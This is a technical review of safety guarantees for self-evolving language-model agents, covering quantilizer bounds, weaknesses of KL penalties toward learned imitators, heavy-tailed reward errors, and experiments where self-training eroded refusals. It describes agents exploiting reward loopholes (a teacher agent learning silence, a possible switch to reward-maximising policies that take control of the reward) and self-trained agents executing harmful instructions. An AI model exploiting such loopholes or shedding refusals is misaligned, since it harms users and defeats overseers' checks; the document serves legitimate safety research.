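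The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the trusted policy's expected harm. Suppose the trusted policy causes a disaster in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk of disaster is at most 1% per attempt. This bound holds even if the scores are badly wrong and nobody knows which actions are dangerous. It also holds for any other method that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted policy.

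To use the bound, developers must know how much harm the trusted policy does, and its average performance may not show this. Suppose half of a worker's habits have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half do hidden harm of 100. The hidden effects average to zero, but a quantilizer with q at 0.5 might select only the harmful half and do 100 of harm on average. Carey shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when there is an upper limit on how much better an action can be than its score. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

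Carey also tested the method on three games where the reward differed from the real aim. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. Agents trained to maximise the given reward did badly at the real aim in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. However, a quantilizer substantially outperformed plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q at 0.01. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse, even though one of these, a pinball game, was the only game to which the guarantee applied. *When to use quantilization* recommends the method when some fairly common actions do much better than imitation, and recommends imitation otherwise.

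### Why the bound weakens over repeated rounds

A self-evolving agent's updated policy helps to produce the next round's data. If developers treat it as the new trusted policy, each round multiplies the bound by another 1/q. The following figures are a simple extension of the quantilizer bound, not results from Carey's paper. They again start from a risk of 1 in 10,000:

| Most that an action's probability can grow in a round | Bound after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
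|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.011% | 0.012% | 0.026% |
| 2 times | 0.02% | 0.04% | 10% |
| 100 times (q = 0.01) | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With q at 0.01, the guarantee is useless after two rounds, because the bound reaches 100% and no risk can be higher. Measuring every round from the original trusted policy would keep the bound at 1%, but would also limit how much the agent could learn.

Q-Evolve's clipping appears to apply to single tokens, whose ratios multiply, so its limits are probably looser than those in the first row. With a limit of 1.1 per token, a series of ten five-token commands can become 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. In the example, the upper bound would then be 1.2% after one round and would reach 100% after two. Q-Evolve doesn't guarantee even these bounds, because clipping is not a hard limit. The bounds don't show that the agent is likely to become dangerous, but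 small updates alone can't establish that it is still safe.

### A KL penalty towards a learned imitator

A KL penalty limits the average change in the policy but doesn't cap each action's probability. It is clearly safer in one respect than a limit on total variation, the distance used in Zhuang and colleagues' guarantee, because a limit on KL divergence rules out any action that the trusted policy never takes. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets an agent give such an action a 1% probability.

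This protection is weaker if the penalty uses a learned copy of the trusted policy. Developers can't calculate how likely a human expert is to take each possible action, so they train a model to imitate the expert and penalise distance from that model. Imitation makes KL(expert‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖expert). Suppose an expert never deletes a log file and the imitator does so 1% of the time. KL(expert‖imitator) is only 0.01. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, yet KL(agent‖expert) is infinite.

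Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an agent in a situation unlike any in the demonstrations. The demonstrations don't show what the expert would do there, so a careful imitator has to give some probability to many behaviours, including ones the expert would never choose. It gives more probability to behaviours that a short computer program could produce. These can include a policy of maximising reward, because a short program can describe it as a search for high reward. The agent can therefore switch to such a policy with only a modest increase in KL divergence from the imitator.

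The agent incurs most of that KL divergence only once, when it switches. If the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to a permanent switch, the total KL divergence is at most log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, however long the agent acts afterwards. Collecting more demonstrations barely helps, because new situations that are simple to describe keep arising.

The proof uses an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which combines every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Real systems can only approximate it, and Cohen and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their negative results. The danger also depends on the assumptions that the agent is capable enough to find a policy with nearly the maximum reward and that such a policy is harmful, for instance because it involves taking control of the reward.

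### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect using the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the imitator. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which scored 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the budget-20 agents' in 89% of comparisons and to the budget-10 agents' in 85%.

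A KL divergence of 10 roughly corresponds to behaviour that the imitator, Mixtral, would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its KL divergence from Mixtral suggested. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the proportion of silences was equal or higher, although the average divergence per token was lower. A small penalty per token therefore gives little assurance that a long attempt is safe.

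The experiment supports only part of the theory. Training amplified a simple behaviour, silence, to which the imitator already gave some probability. But silence is simple whatever the reward, so the result doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. The results come from seven training runs, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little.

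One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the expert. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. A KL penalty towards the imitator is then at least as strict as one towards the expert. When the plausible models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. Nobody yet has a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model.

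Q-Evolve also begins by imitating experts, so its KL penalty could have the same weakness if the reference policy is the imitation-trained one. However, each Q-Evolve update learns only from recorded actions, so the agent would have to happen to try a harmful high-reward behaviour while collecting attempts before an update could reinforce it. After that, the behaviour would be in the pool with a real reward, and staying close to the data would no longer discourage it.

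### When errors in the reward can be very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a different problem with KL penalties, which occurs when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Very large errors are then rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to deter the agent from seeking them out.

As an illustration, suppose an agent moves 1% of its probability onto outputs whose reward is too high by at least x. The KL cost depends on how likely the original policy was to produce such outputs. The table compares a heavy-tailed case, in which that probability is 1/x², with a light-tailed case, in which it is e⁻ˣ:

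| Size of the error (x) | Minimum false reward gained, on average | KL cost, heavy-tailed | KL cost, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.22 | about 10,000 |

In the light-tailed case, the penalty grows with the false reward, so the agent gains nothing from the change if the penalty weight is slightly above 1. In the heavy-tailed case, the false reward eventually exceeds the penalty, whatever the weight. The agent can then get a very large average reward while 99% of its behaviour stays the same and its real performance hardly improves.

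The argument requires errors that can be arbitrarily large. In Q-Evolve's three benchmarks, the final reward lies between 0 and 1, so an error in it cannot exceed 1. The argument applies more to a learned reward model with no upper limit on its scores. But a limit on the reward does not limit the damage an agent can do. A program might give an agent a reward of 1 for completing a bank transfer, however much money it sent to the wrong account.

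### What self-training did to refusals

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later training on unrelated tasks can weaken this habit. Shao and colleagues measured the effect in models that had trained themselves with a method called Absolute-Zero. One model writes coding tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks both the tasks and the answers. Shao and colleagues gave four models harmful requests before and after this training. The first three columns show the percentage of responses judged safe, and the last shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused:

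| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Some of the smaller drops on HarmBench and HEx-PHI could be chance, since those benchmarks have 400 and 300 requests, but chance is a less likely explanation on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell most sharply. The smaller Coder model refused about 50 of 160 such requests before training and one afterwards. When Shao and colleagues repeated the self-training on the two 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually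 over 200 steps.

The self-generated data contained no explicitly harmful material, so a filter for harmful content would not have prevented the decline. An interpreter check on the tasks, similar to Pu and colleagues' gate, did not preserve refusals either.

Agents also became less safe in two further experiments. One used AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The other tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. SEAgent completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before training and 55.3% afterwards. After training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided. Unsafe behaviour involving CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to block automated visitors, became less common. The 140 test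 cases covered ten kinds of situation, so the results for any one kind are uncertain.

Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow and that repeated practice at reaching goals may teach an agent to neglect other constraints. Their experiments don't test these explanations and include no comparison group trained for equally long on harmless data written by people. They cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened safety even when users did not intend it, so the decline may come from further training in general rather than from self-generated data in particular.

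Extra safety training after the self-training raised the smaller Base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%. That gain is only 13 of the 400 requests, so it could be due to chance. In an agent that changed its memory instead of its weights, refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling that agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision raised the figure to 66.9%. Monitoring and rollback could limit such losses, but only if the tests after each round include harmful requests as well as ordinary tasks.

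*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider risks, mainly those from deliberate attacks. Its central concern is that a malicious instruction that would normally affect one session can persist in an agent's memory or training data and influence later versions. It also cites a 2025 study of the "alignment tipping process" as evidence that small disturbances can compound into serious misalignment. Both concerns apply to an agent that learns from its own records, although neither is evidence of how often such failures would occur under Q-Evolve.

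### What remains untested for Q-Evolve

*Self-evolving LLM Agents with In-distribution Optimization* reports task scores but no measure of safety. Shao and colleagues' self-trained models used other methods, so their results can't show whether Q-Evolve would weaken refusals more or less than those methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot less when their KL divergence on the new task was smaller, so Q-Evolve's small updates might preserve more of the original safety training. But its pool of household, shopping and science tasks contains no harmful requests. The clipping and the KL penalty limit changes only on these recorded tasks, and updates to the shared weights can also change how the agent responds to a request for malicious code.

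A direct test would train copies of one safety-trained model, some using Q-Evolve with loose or tight limits and others using an online method. Researchers would compare the copies at equal task scores, because a method that teaches the agent very little would also change its refusals very little. After each round, they would give every copy the same harmful requests, along with tasks in which the quickest solution causes damage. More copies could train with refusal examples in the pool. If only those copies kept refusing, the protection would come more from what the pool contained than from how closely the agent stayed to it.
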